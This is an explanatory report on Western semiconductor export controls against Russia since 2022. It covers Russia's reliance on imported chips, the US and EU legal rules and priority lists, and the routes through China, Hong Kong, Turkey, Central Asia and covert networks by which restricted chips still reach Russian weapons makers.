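# Semiconductor export controls on Russia since 2022 as a test of denying chips to a hostile power

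## Russia's dependence on foreign chips and what the case can test

Semiconductor export controls on Russia legally restrict the sale or transfer of chips, chipmaking equipment, and related software and know-how to Russian buyers. Narrow controls date from 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. They were greatly broadened from 24 February 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the United States and its allies began imposing financial sanctions and export bans in response. The states with matching controls, referred to here as the coalition, came to include the US, the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

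Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so the export controls are a rare recent test of how well a group of states can deny chips to a hostile nuclear power, and how that power reacts. The results matter beyond Russia because the US also restricts sales of AI chips to China, another nuclear-armed rival. But the chips in a Russian missile have little in common with those in an AI data centre, and comparing the two cases requires some knowledge of chipmaking.

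### Designing a chip and making one

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny electrical switches that together store data or do calculations. Engineers use specialised software to plan where every transistor and wire goes. A factory then prints the plan onto silicon, layer by layer, in a step called lithography. Some companies both design and make chips, but many only design them and pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

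Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres. The names no longer match any one physical measurement, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process, which fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for each calculation.

No country controls the whole semiconductor supply chain. Shagina and Kilcrease (2022), in *Can Russia Rebuild Its Tech Sector with China's Help?*, point out that US and Dutch firms dominate chipmaking equipment, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines. Because of this concentration, export controls can restrict access to advanced chips much more effectively than access to older ones.

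### Ordinary chips for weapons, scarce chips for AI

A missile or drone needs chips to read its sensors, work out its position, steer and keep radio contact. These tasks take little computing power by current standards, and chips made on fifteen- or twenty-year-old process nodes can do most of them. These mature chips are cheap, and manufacturers make them in huge numbers for cars, household appliances and industrial machinery.

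Russia uses the Orlan-10 drone to find Ukrainian troops and vehicles for its forces to strike. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) lists some of the drone's parts, including a Texas Instruments chip of a kind common in heating and air-conditioning systems and microcircuits from Freescale Semiconductor, whose components also go into weather stations and washing machines. Feldstein and Brauer call such technologies "omni-use" because every part of a modern economy runs on them, and they doubt that export controls suit such goods.

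Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from Russia's use of everyday chips in weapons. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, testified that Ukrainians had reported finding Russian equipment full of chips from dishwashers and refrigerators. Shagina and Kilcrease, writing in June 2022, took reports like this as a sign that the army was running short. Feldstein and Brauer, writing in March 2024, counted the use of everyday chips among the reasons for Russia's resilience, since a chip from a microwave oven is often good enough for a cruise missile. The later reading fits the engineering better. Weapons and appliances can use the same types of chip, so finding one in a weapon does not show that it was stripped from an appliance. Ordinary chips do tolerate extreme temperatures less well than military-grade ones, and Russian engineers have had to protect them with heat sinks and thick insulation.

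Training an AI model, by contrast, involves repeatedly multiplying enormous tables of numbers. Developers split the work among thousands of AI accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic, which run together for weeks. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it on a 4-nanometre-class process. Older chips can do the same calculations, but a developer would need so many more of them, and so much more electricity, that a large training run would be impractical.

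Very few factories can make such chips, which is part of China's difficulty. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) name fabrication as one of three bottlenecks that hold back China's AI chip ambitions, and they want much tighter limits on the lithography machines that Chinese plants can still import. A Russian arms maker, by contrast, needs modest numbers of parts that distributors all over the world keep in stock. On that basis alone, Russia looks harder to cut off than China.

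### Where Russia got its chips before the war

Imports were by far the most important of Russia's three sources of chips before 2022, according to the historian Chris Miller's *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*. Russian companies bought most of their chips from Western firms or from distributors that carried Western brands. Shagina and Kilcrease, using United Nations trade data, put Russia's imports in 2020 at roughly $1.25 billion of integrated circuits and about $400 million of simpler semiconductor devices. In 2021, nearly a third of its imported chips came from China, 14 per cent from Malaysia, 12.6 per cent from Taiwan and 11 per cent from Vietnam. The Malaysian and Vietnamese shares probably reflect the final packaging of chips, which both countries do for foreign firms, so the place a chip shipped from is a poor guide to whose chip it was.

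Russian firms also designed chips and paid foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make them. Miller describes this trade as small, with mostly government customers. The best-known designers were Baikal Electronics and the Moscow Center for SPARC Technologies (MCST), whose processors were meant to replace those of Intel and AMD but were not close to doing so. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, tested servers with MCST's Elbrus processor and rejected them as technically inadequate. Russia also still depended on foreign manufacturing, since a Taiwanese factory could stop making the chips at any time.

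The remaining source was Russia's own factories, which were few, old and worked largely for the state. The leading one, Mikron, sold power-management chips, radio tags and chips for bank cards. Estimates of how far behind the factories were differ. Shagina and Kilcrease credit Mikron with processes at 180 and 90 nanometres, neither of them in mass production, at a time when TSMC was preparing for 2. Feldstein and Brauer put Russian factories at 65 nanometres, about fifteen years behind the United States. The figures may differ because a plant can demonstrate a process without being able to run it in volume. Either level of technology would be adequate for many weapons parts. But the factories ran on imported equipment and materials, so even chips made in Russia depended on foreign suppliers.

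The Russian government knew about the weakness and did little to fix it. It began pushing for self-sufficiency in 2014, and in January 2020 it approved a strategy to raise the Russian share of the domestic electronics market to 59 per cent by revenue. In October 2021 it announced 1.2 billion roubles for Russia's chip industry, well under $20 million at the time, while the US Congress was preparing $52 billion for American chipmaking. Angstrem-T, a company that had tried to open a new chip factory in Russia, had already gone bankrupt after the US Commerce Department targeted it in 2018.

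### The narrower controls after 2014

Western controls before 2022 left most of this trade alone. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014) banned exports of listed dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, only where they might be for military use or a military buyer. National authorities could still license military sales under contracts signed before 1 August 2014. A companion measure, the Council's *Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2014), banned arms exports to Russia and arms imports from it.

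The US took the same approach that September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russian Sanctions* (2014) required exporters to get a licence to send certain listed goods to Russia if they knew the goods were for a military use or user. The Bureau, the Commerce Department office that administers these controls, also blacklisted five Russian defence firms and five energy companies, though it restricted the energy companies only for deepwater, Arctic and shale projects. It said its general policy was to help American firms export for civilian purposes.

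The US list of goods restricted for military users did not include ordinary electronic components until 29 June 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) added them, along with lower-grade chipmaking equipment. A separate rule already covered certain microprocessors, but for nearly six years the main US restriction on military sales to Russia did not cover most of the chips that Russian weapons use.

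The rule still depended on what the exporter knew, even with the longer list. The Bureau wrote in 2020 that it received only two or three licence applications a year for military sales to China, Russia and Venezuela combined, and it thought exporters did not apply because they expected a refusal. That is plausible, but a distributor who never finds out who the final customer is also has no reason to apply. Feldstein and Brauer note that Russian defence buyers had foreign suppliers from before 2014, and these ties were still available when the coalition moved to controls on the whole country in 2022.

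### Coercing, degrading and delaying

A state that cuts another off from chips can have three aims. It may want to coerce the target into changing its policy by imposing or threatening harm. It may want to degrade what the target can build, whatever the target's leaders decide. Or it may want to delay the target in reaching some capability. A state can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, a government that refuses to end a war may still have fewer missiles to fight it with. A two-year delay is worth a great deal if the state that imposed it uses the time, but almost nothing otherwise.

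The EU's 2014 regulation was openly coercive. Its preamble stated that the measures were meant to raise the costs of Russia's actions and promote a peaceful settlement, and that they could be suspended. In February 2022, the stated aim shifted to degrading Russia's capabilities. On the day of the invasion, President Biden promised to "degrade" Russia's "industrial capacity for years to come" and to hit the modernisation of its military, according to the speech transcript in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *President Joe Biden on Russia-Ukraine crisis* (2022). In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022), Thea Rozman Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, also spoke of degrading Russia's military capabilities. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in the Commission's *President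 von der Leyen and HR/VP Borrell condemn the barbaric attack* (2022) that the EU would weaken Russia's economic base and its capacity to modernise. Shagina and Kilcrease saw this as a generational change, because states had used export controls mainly for arms control and were now using them to reduce one country's ability to project military power.

Coercion remained an aim. In the White House's *Joined by Allies and Partners, the United States Imposes Devastating Costs* (2022), US officials promised to keep imposing costs on President Putin "if he does not change course". Daleep Singh, Biden's deputy national security adviser for international economics, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022) that a Russian turn towards respecting its neighbours' borders and sovereignty would be "a different situation". But he named no concession that would lift the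 controls, and coercion works poorly when the target cannot tell what would end it. Expectations were low in any case. Although officials had spent weeks presenting the threat of sanctions as a deterrent, Biden said on the day of the invasion, in the Washington Examiner's *Biden on Russia*, that "no one expected the sanctions to prevent anything from happening".

Delay was the least explicit of the three. The clearest statement came from outside government, in press comments by Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022). She expected the controls to freeze Russia's technology at its existing level, because Russian users would be unable to buy new generations as their electronics, aircraft and ships wore out. Officials said the effects would build "over time", which is consistent with this view, but none named a capability and a date.

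The speeches also put too much emphasis on cutting-edge technology, which Russian weapons mostly do not use. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) extended licence requirements to many lower-level items, on the ground that Russia needed them and could not make them. Degrading Russia's arms industry depended on keeping out these basic parts, which are the hardest to block.

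### The leakage test and the escalation test

Two tests can help organize the evidence. The leakage test assesses how well the denial holds by measuring the restricted goods that reach Russia despite the controls: how much gets through, how late it arrives and what it costs.

It is hard to judge how much the controls have reduced the number of chips reaching Russia. Nobody can observe what Russia would have bought without them, so analysts usually use pre-war imports as the baseline. But a country at war wants more chips for weapons, and may want fewer for cars if its car plants have stopped. Imports at the 2021 level could therefore mean either plenty or a shortage for the arms factories. Dollar values also mislead, because a buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money.

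Delays can range from weeks for a parcel of components to many years for a new factory. Cost includes the price as well as less visible burdens, such as inferior parts and engineers' time. How much the added cost matters depends on the aim of the controls. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 worth of chips. Doubling the price of the chips raises the price of the missile by only 0.5%, which will hardly reduce the number of missiles, but it could ruin a maker of cheap consumer electronics.

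The escalation test is whether the chip controls led Russia to move to a more dangerous form or wider scope of conflict, anything from sabotage to nuclear threats or war with NATO. Their effect is hard to isolate because they were announced alongside other measures. In the same speech, Biden announced sanctions on Russia's largest banks and the dispatch of more US forces to Germany, and he cited more than $650 million in military aid to Ukraine. A Russian threat in the following weeks could have been a response to any of these, or to events on the battlefield. Attributing an act to the chip controls requires more specific evidence, such as Russian officials citing them as the reason, a target connected with the chip supply, or timing that matches new controls more closely than events in the war.

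US officials thought that economic pressure could provoke its target. At the White House briefing, a reporter asked Singh why Biden had said that nobody expected the sanctions to prevent anything. Singh replied that if the whole financial package had been imposed before the invasion, Putin might have called it an escalation and used it to justify an attack, or might have decided that, since he had already been punished for invading, he should go ahead and do it. Washington imposed the broad export controls only after the war had begun. Russia's conduct since then can therefore show whether a cut-off led a nuclear-armed state already at war to go further, but not whether the same cut-off in peacetime would have helped to start a war.

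## What the 2022 controls forbid and how they reach foreign-made goods

The American controls on Russia are amendments to the Export Administration Regulations, under which the Commerce Department licenses exports of civilian and dual-use goods. These regulations apply to almost everything of US origin, wherever it is, and to some goods made abroad. The more sensitive items have entries on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories numbered 0 to 9. Everything else is labeled EAR99. *The New Russia Export Controls* (Kilcrease 2022) gives pencils and toothbrushes as examples of EAR99 goods. But many simple electronic parts are also EAR99, and this left a gap in the controls on chips for a year.

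### The licence requirement and the policy of denial

In its rule of 24 February 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence to send Russia anything in categories 3 to 9 of its control list, which include electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors, navigation equipment, ships and aircraft. The rule also required a licence to re-export these goods to Russia from a third country or transfer them between holders inside Russia. According to Kilcrease, 58 entries on the list, some covering microelectronics, had not previously required a licence for Russia. Most were low-grade items that the US had kept only from countries such as North Korea.

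The licence requirement amounted to a ban because officials applied a "policy of denial", refusing applications as a matter of course. Many sensitive exports to Russia had previously faced a "presumption of denial", which an applicant could sometimes overcome. Under the new policy, in Kilcrease's view, applying was a waste of time and money. Officials still judged some applications case by case, including those for flight safety, humanitarian needs, civil telecommunications and the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies. The rule also barred exporters from knowingly sending the Russian military almost any American product except food and medicine.

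### Two rules for goods made abroad

Most of Russia's imported chips came from factories in Asia, so a ban on American exports alone would have missed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added two foreign direct product rules. According to the bureau's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under US law if its maker used specified US technology or software to produce it, or if the plant contains a "major component" that is itself a product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single American-designed tester on a production line can be enough.

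The US had used this kind of rule in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Kilcrease wrote that the Huawei rule applied to virtually all chips in the world because American tools and design software are so common in the industry. In 2022 the Bureau used such a rule against a whole country for the first time.

The country-wide rule applied to items on the Commerce Control List when the seller knew they were going to Russia, or into parts or machines made in or bound for Russia. It did not apply to EAR99 goods.

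The military end user rule was stricter. It initially covered 49 companies marked "footnote 3" on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist. A seller anywhere needed a licence to supply them with products of US technology, including EAR99 goods other than food and medicine, and officials would refuse every application. The rule applied whether the listed company was the buyer, a middleman or the final user.

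Both rules depend on what the seller knows. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape liability by declining to ask. But a manufacturer that sells to a distributor and sees no sign of a Russian customer breaks neither rule. The 2014 military controls had the same weakness.

### The exemption for partner countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted exports from countries that had committed to "substantially similar" controls. The EU's 27 members, the UK, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were exempt from the start. South Korea joined them in March 2022, and Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein in April. The Bureau added Taiwan to *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746*, the list of exempt countries, only on 27 February 2023, so for the first year the American product rules applied directly to exports from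 Taiwan, a major chipmaker. In all, 38 partners are exempt.

Exempt countries also have more freedom to use American parts. US law separately covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that low-level components do not count towards that share when the finished product is exported from an exempt country. Kilcrease called this degree of allied cooperation unprecedented and expected it to help enforcement, because allied officials would police their own exporters. But a good missing from a partner's list could lawfully leave that country even if the US would have forbidden the sale.

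### From technical descriptions to customs codes

In 2022 a factory in a non-exempt country could still sell an ordinary Russian distributor an EAR99 chip, meaning one subject to U.S. export rules but not on the Commerce Control List. Kilcrease noted that even some graphics chips used for AI might not be on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security began to close this gap a year later, after investigators found American-branded parts in Iranian drones that Russia was using in Ukraine. Its *Export Control Measures Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2023) extended the country-wide rule to twelve customs codes, including those for integrated circuits. These codes are six-digit numbers from the Harmonized System, which customs authorities around the world use to classify goods. The rule applies to any product under a listed code, however simple. The Bureau pointed out that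 American-branded parts are not necessarily made in the United States, which is why it needed a rule for foreign-made goods.

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2023) added 1,224 codes to a separate list of industrial goods. The list then included every code in the three customs chapters that contain most machinery, electrical equipment and instruments, but it applies only to goods already under US jurisdiction. The list for low-grade goods made abroad, the Bureau's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 746*, is much shorter. Its December 2024 version has 53 codes: the 50 on the Common High Priority List and three for engines and engine parts.

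These controls were still in force on 20 July 2026, according to *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The text requires a licence for every entry in all ten categories of the Commerce Control List, and keeps the policy of denial, both product rules, and the partner exemption. It also applies to Belarus, which the US added in March 2022 to stop goods passing through it to Russia.

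### The EU's rules and the differences between lists

The EU imposed its controls by amending Regulation 833/2014. On 25 February 2022, it widened the ban on dual-use exports for military purposes to cover all buyers and uses in Russia, with limited exceptions. It also added an annex of goods that might help Russia's military and technological development, including ordinary electronics that the normal dual-use list leaves out. Later amendments added long lists of industrial goods.

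The EU regulation differs legally from the American system mainly in who must obey it. It binds people and companies inside the EU, EU citizens and EU-registered companies anywhere, and anyone else for business done at least partly in the EU. It has no foreign direct product rule, so a chip does not fall under EU law merely because it was made with a Dutch machine, even though most advanced chip factories use lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

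The coalition members' lists also differed. The Bureau said it added the 1,224 new codes partly to catch up with its partners, which had therefore been banning some goods that the US still allowed. In the same rule it added four lithium compounds because its partners already controlled them. The US also numbered goods differently from its partners until 2023, when it replaced its own export codes with six-digit codes like those they generally used, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls, Sanctions and Tariffs*.

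The EU was still adding measures in late 2026. It agreed a new package on 23 July (Euronews, *EU agrees new sanctions on Russia as Greece secures LNG exemption*, 2026). On 12 October it imposed restrictions on 826 companies and 743 individuals in Russia's military industry, its largest single set of listings since the invasion (Council of the EU, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026).

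### The Common High Priority List

Because the controls cover thousands of codes, companies and customs officers needed to know which to watch most closely. The US, EU, UK and Japan drew up a shared list of 50 codes covering goods Russia seeks for its weapons. South Korea and Taiwan, two of the largest chip producers, did not help write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) sorts the codes into four tiers, two of them subdivided.

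| Tier | Codes | Typical goods | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Critical to precision-guided weapons; no Russian production; few makers worldwide |
| 2 | 5 | Radio and network equipment, capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers coalition goods |
| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, connectors, antennas | Used in weapons, but more suppliers exist |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, aircraft parts, optical sights | Mechanical and other weapons parts |
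| 4.A | 11 | Chipmaking machines, circuit boards, test instruments | Needed to make and test electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and parts | Needed to make metal parts |

The list is a warning about where diversion is most likely. The prohibitions themselves are in each member's own export rules.

The four Tier 1 codes are 8542.31 for processors and controllers, 8542.32 for memory, 8542.33 for amplifiers and 8542.39 for other integrated circuits. Together they cover practically every finished chip, whatever its quality. The Bureau notes that the 50 codes include both EAR99 parts and items under 3A090, the control-list entry for AI accelerators. A customs record under 8542.31 could therefore refer to a washing machine controller or a costly server processor. Trade statistics use the same codes, so they cannot separate the two either. Tier 1 goods are described as having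 few makers, but this fits particular branded parts in Russian missiles better than the codes as a whole.

### Chipmaking equipment and machine tools

Chipmaking equipment belongs to category 3, so the February 2022 rule applied to it from the first day. The priority list has three codes for it: 8486.10 for machines that make wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which factories print chips; 8486.20 for machines that make the chips; and 8486.40 for machines that make lithography masks or assemble finished devices. The country-wide rule now applies to all three even when the machine is foreign-made and EAR99. However, EU law governs lithography machines exported from the Netherlands, because Dutch exports are exempt from the American product rules.

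Machine tools, which cut the metal parts of missiles and guns, are in category 2 of the control list. The new licence requirement of February 2022 did not cover that category, although older rules already required a licence for the most precise models. The Bureau later extended the requirement to the whole list and gave machine tools their own tier.

In August 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security also tried to make the many foreign machine tools Russia already owned less useful. Its *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) restricted the software that runs computer-controlled machines. The Bureau acknowledged that machines in Russia probably had a version installed already, so the restriction mainly blocks updates that fix faults or improve performance, and a machine can work for years without them.

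### A microcontroller's route from Malaysia to Moscow

A microcontroller is a small chip that combines a processor and memory and usually runs a single device. Suppose an American company designs and brands one, a plant in Malaysia makes it, and a trader in Hong Kong sells it to a firm in Moscow.

US jurisdiction depends on the American technology behind the chip and the equipment in the plant, not the brand. Since the chip's customs code is 8542.31, the country-wide rule can apply even if the chip is EAR99. Before February 2023, the rule did not cover EAR99 chips, so the Hong Kong trader could have sold an EAR99 version to any Moscow firm that was not a listed military end user.

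The seller can legally ship the chip from Malaysia to Hong Kong without a US licence unless it knows that the chip will go on to Russia. If the American company knew, or ignored obvious signs, it could face civil or criminal penalties, and US authorities can punish it more easily than any other party.

The trader has no such defence, because it knows where its customer is. It needs a US licence to ship the chip to Moscow, and officials would refuse one, so the sale breaks American law even if no American is involved and the chip never enters the United States. If the buyer has a footnote 3 marking, the military end user rule applies as well. The US can blacklist the trader or freeze any assets it has under US jurisdiction. Prosecutors can also charge it, though they would need to get hold of a defendant before a trial.

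The Bureau's August 2024 rule gave almost exactly this case as an example. A company in a third country that sends American-branded, foreign-made components to a Russian trading firm with a record of supplying the arms industry can now receive the footnote 3 marking itself. Its suppliers then need a licence for nearly any product of US technology once they know the company is a party to the sale, even if they don't know the goods are going to Russia, which makes ignorance of the destination a much weaker defence.

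The trader can respond by opening another company. In 2025 the US introduced an "Affiliates Rule" that would have automatically blacklisted firms at least half-owned by listed ones. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, the Bureau suspended the rule less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China and moved its start date to 10 November 2026.

If the Moscow firm resells the chip to a missile plant, it breaks American law again. Washington can blacklist the firm too, but no Russian court will enforce the American law against it.

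Hong Kong's customs officers are best placed to stop the parcel. But Hong Kong enforces UN sanctions, not those of individual states, and the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, has never banned chip sales to Russia. US officials claim authority over the sale but cannot open the parcel. EU law applies only if an EU person or company, such as a German freight firm, is involved or part of the business takes place in the EU.

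### States outside the coalition

China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not join the coalition. Neither they nor Hong Kong and Malaysia are among the 38 exempt partners. The UN has not imposed a ban, so they have no international duty to impose one. A trader in Dubai or Istanbul can therefore break American law by selling a chip to Russia without breaking any matching law at home.

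The American rules apply more broadly to companies in countries that stayed out, because the exemption covers only exports from partner countries. Washington claims more authority over a chip sale by a trader in Istanbul than over the same sale from Munich. But German customs officers and prosecutors can enforce the EU's ban in Munich, while in Istanbul the US has to rely on Turkish cooperation or on penalties it can impose from a distance, such as blacklisting or secondary sanctions.

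The same rules cover Chinese-branded chips when a Chinese factory makes them with American tools or software. Most Chinese factories did so in 2022, if Kilcrease's description of the industry is right. Neither product rule applies to chips made without any of the specified American technology, software or equipment. Beijing has no matching ban to enforce, and a Chinese company that sells only to Chinese and Russian customers has less to lose from an American blacklisting than one that needs American suppliers.

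## How restricted chips reach Russia through third countries

The Hong Kong trader in the microcontroller example is one of the parties that may handle a chip between the factory and a Russian weapons plant. Investigators rarely see the whole supply chain, so they piece it together from chipmakers' sales records, Russian customs data and the markings on parts from missiles and drones that came down in Ukraine.

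### From the chipmaker to the weapons plant

Chipmakers sell some of their output directly and much of the rest through authorised distributors, which keep stock and supply many smaller buyers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) examined how AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments track these sales. All four companies said their direct customers were not the main source of the chips in Russia, and the Subcommittee concluded that the chips must come from "customers of customers". Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, presents similar findings from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons. Its investigators found that diversion typically happens after the chip leaves the maker, often at the distributor level, and found no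 evidence that any maker had shipped missile or drone parts directly to Russia since the invasion.

A chipmaker usually loses track of a chip once the distributor's customer resells it. When asked to trace chips from Russian weapons, AMD could give the manufacturing date and, for some chips, the distributor and the intended user. But knowing the intended user is little help if that user was a broker or resold the chip. Infineon, a German chipmaker, told ICIJ that following a product's resale throughout its life was "extremely challenging" (*Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine*, 2026).

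Chipmakers could still have learned more about where their chips went. In July 2023, someone emailed Texas Instruments about a customer of its largest distributor. The email named the types of parts and the companies they were meant for, and included photographs of boxes that the sender believed were going to Russia. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Texas Instruments and the distributor both blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments never audited the distributor's export controls. Analog Devices did more to monitor its sales and stopped selling through brokers and third-party websites. Its screening team blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023, though how much of that would have reached Russia is unknown.

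Some buyers ordered directly from the manufacturer. On Texas Instruments' website, a customer only had to tick a box to confirm that the chips were not for a military user. Bloomberg's *Russia's Military Found Surprisingly Simple Way to Buy US Chips* (2024) drew on a cache of supply-chain records. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary, *Russian military suppliers exploit loophole to source US microchips*, Russian distributors had connected the Texas Instruments store to their own sales platforms. Customers in Russia could see stock and prices and place an order, which a firm outside Russia then filled. In such cases, the manufacturer cannot see where the chips go after the first sale.

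The next link is usually a small trading company. Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication, searched Russian customs records for 2022 and found 3,292 chip transactions worth at least $100,000 each, according to Re: Russia's *The One-Sided Fence* (2023). About 70% of them, worth over $740 million, involved American brands. Hong Kong and mainland China accounted for 1,774 of the American-brand transactions, worth more than $570 million. Nikkei's figure for the same months of 2021 was 230 transactions worth $51 million, according to eeNews Europe's *Chinese firms breaking Russian embargo with US chips*. These counts exclude smaller shipments.

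One of the sellers, Agu Information Technology, opened in Hong Kong in April 2022 with a residential building as its registered address. It said it was an Intel distributor, but Intel denied this. In the second half of 2022 it sold $18.74 million of chips to Mistral, a Russian firm that also had no business before the war. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) describes the same pattern of short-lived companies on both sides of the border, with a new one appearing soon after the US sanctions another.

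Sometimes the seller and the buyer have the same owner. Nikkei found that DEXP International, a Hong Kong company affiliated with the Russian electronics retailer DNS, sold $2.53 million of Intel and AMD products to a Russian firm called Atlas. Nikkei could not find out how Atlas used the chips. A co-owner of DNS also owned Atlas, so some of them may have gone into ordinary computers rather than weapons.

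The last sale takes place inside Russia, where foreign researchers have the least information. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), a Kyiv School of Economics study, found that arms manufacturers generally do not appear as buyers in the customs data, though importers with links to the arms industry, such as Testkomplekt, do. A chip recovered from a weapon can show that its type got through, but tracing it to a particular importer requires the chipmaker's help. By July 2024, Texas Instruments had answered none of the more than 100 tracing requests it had received since August 2022.

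### What each place contributes

Bilousova and colleagues used records of individual Russian imports to work out where each stage of the trade took place. Their figures below cover January to October 2023 and the 45 customs codes then on the Common High Priority List. Semiconductors made up less than a quarter of the goods under these codes by value. The rest included phones, computer parts and network equipment.

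| Stage | Coalition share | Largest shares elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company behind the product | 43.9% | Mainland China 41.0% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | Mainland China 63.1%, Malaysia 5.8% |
| Location of the final seller | 9.7% | Mainland China 38.0%, Hong Kong 30.9%, Turkey 6.9%, UAE 3.3% |
| Place of dispatch to Russia | 4.8% | Mainland China 53.2%, Hong Kong 22.7%, Turkey 5.3%, UAE 5.0% |

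Nearly half of the goods were products of coalition companies, but less than 5% were shipped from coalition territory, where customs officers could have stopped them. Mainland China is involved at every stage. It has its own brands, such as Huawei and Lenovo, and its factories also make many of the Western-branded goods, which can go straight from there to Russia.

Hong Kong mainly provides the trading companies. It has a larger share of the sales than of the shipments, and the reverse is true of mainland China, so some Hong Kong firms are probably selling goods that leave from mainland ports and airports. The Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, an advocacy group, traced nearly $28 million of goods between 2022 and 2024 to one trader, Woeroon Electronic Sourcing, and its sister company in Shenzhen. No government had sanctioned Woeroon when ICIJ reported the findings in February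 2026. Many suppliers exist mostly on paper, and the New York Times found several at a single room near Hong Kong's financial district, according to Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*.

Turkey was among the earliest routes. According to The Moscow Times (2022), Reuters found that chips and other technology reached Russia through Hong Kong, Turkey and Estonia, an EU member, between April and October 2022. Traders set up in Dubai to find electronics for Russian customers. Feldstein and Brauer write that the UAE exported fifteen times more chips to Russia in 2022 than in 2021.

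Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia, so goods that reach either country can continue to Russia without the usual customs checks. The four American chipmakers shipped over 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Researchers from the Kyiv School of Economics, quoted by the journalist Ben Aris, also point to steep rises in EU exports to both countries. These growth rates exaggerate Central Asia's importance, because the trade started from almost nothing. The same chipmakers' sales to China and Hong Kong fell in both 2022 and 2023 but were still orders of magnitude larger, so a diversion that would stand out in Kazakhstan's trade figures could easily go unnoticed in Hong Kong's. However, the Russian import data omit part of the trade within the customs union,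 so they understate the Central Asian route.

In some customs data, recorded imports from Hong Kong dropped suddenly in March 2023, and Malaysia and Thailand became prominent. Kossek and Stewart checked where the suppliers were based and found that Hong Kong firms were still making almost all the sales, so the data do not show that Malaysian or Thai traders took over the business. The records may have begun to list where a chip was made, because they also show goods coming from Taiwan, Vietnam and the United States, and large direct shipments from America to Russia are hard to believe. Hong Kong traders may also have had some goods sent from Malaysia's packaging plants.

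### Parallel imports and covert procurement

Russian law made the importer's job easier. Before the war, a foreign company could use its Russian trademark rights to block parallel imports, which are genuine goods brought into the country without the brand owner's consent. In March 2022 the Russian government authorised exceptions, and that spring the industry ministry published a list of brands and products, including electronics, that anyone could import.

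The change mainly helped shops whose Western suppliers had left, and it does not affect American or European law. But a Russian buyer of Intel processors can declare them openly, without fear that Intel will ask a Russian court to seize them. This may be one reason Russian customs records name so many Western brands.

Russian trade officials also shared tips in weekly emails about foreign ports that would transfer goods, according to Feldstein and Brauer, who cite The New York Times. One was Tanger Med in Morocco, where workers moved electronics from Asia onto ships bound for Russia. The potential trade there was about $10 million a year, according to leaked emails, which is small compared with the Hong Kong sales.

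The Carnegie Endowment (2023) relayed a warning that Russia's intelligence services were helping to build new routes to Western microelectronics. The best-documented case is a network that ran through Estonia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two members of the network arranged funding and shipping routes and gave purchasing tasks to Boris Livshits, a former Brooklyn resident. Livshits used shell companies and bank accounts in the New York area to buy from American companies. Vadim Konoshchenok, a suspected officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, then shipped the goods from Estonia to Russia or carried them over the border himself.

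Estonian border officers stopped Konoshchenok on 27 October 2022 with 35 types of semiconductors and other electronic parts. Police arrested him that December, and a search of his warehouse found about 375 pounds of American ammunition, the U.S. Department of Justice said. Estonia extradited him to the United States in July 2023, and he returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Prosecutors linked the network to Serniya, a Moscow procurement company. Its alleged clients included the defence ministry, the FSB and the foreign intelligence service, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

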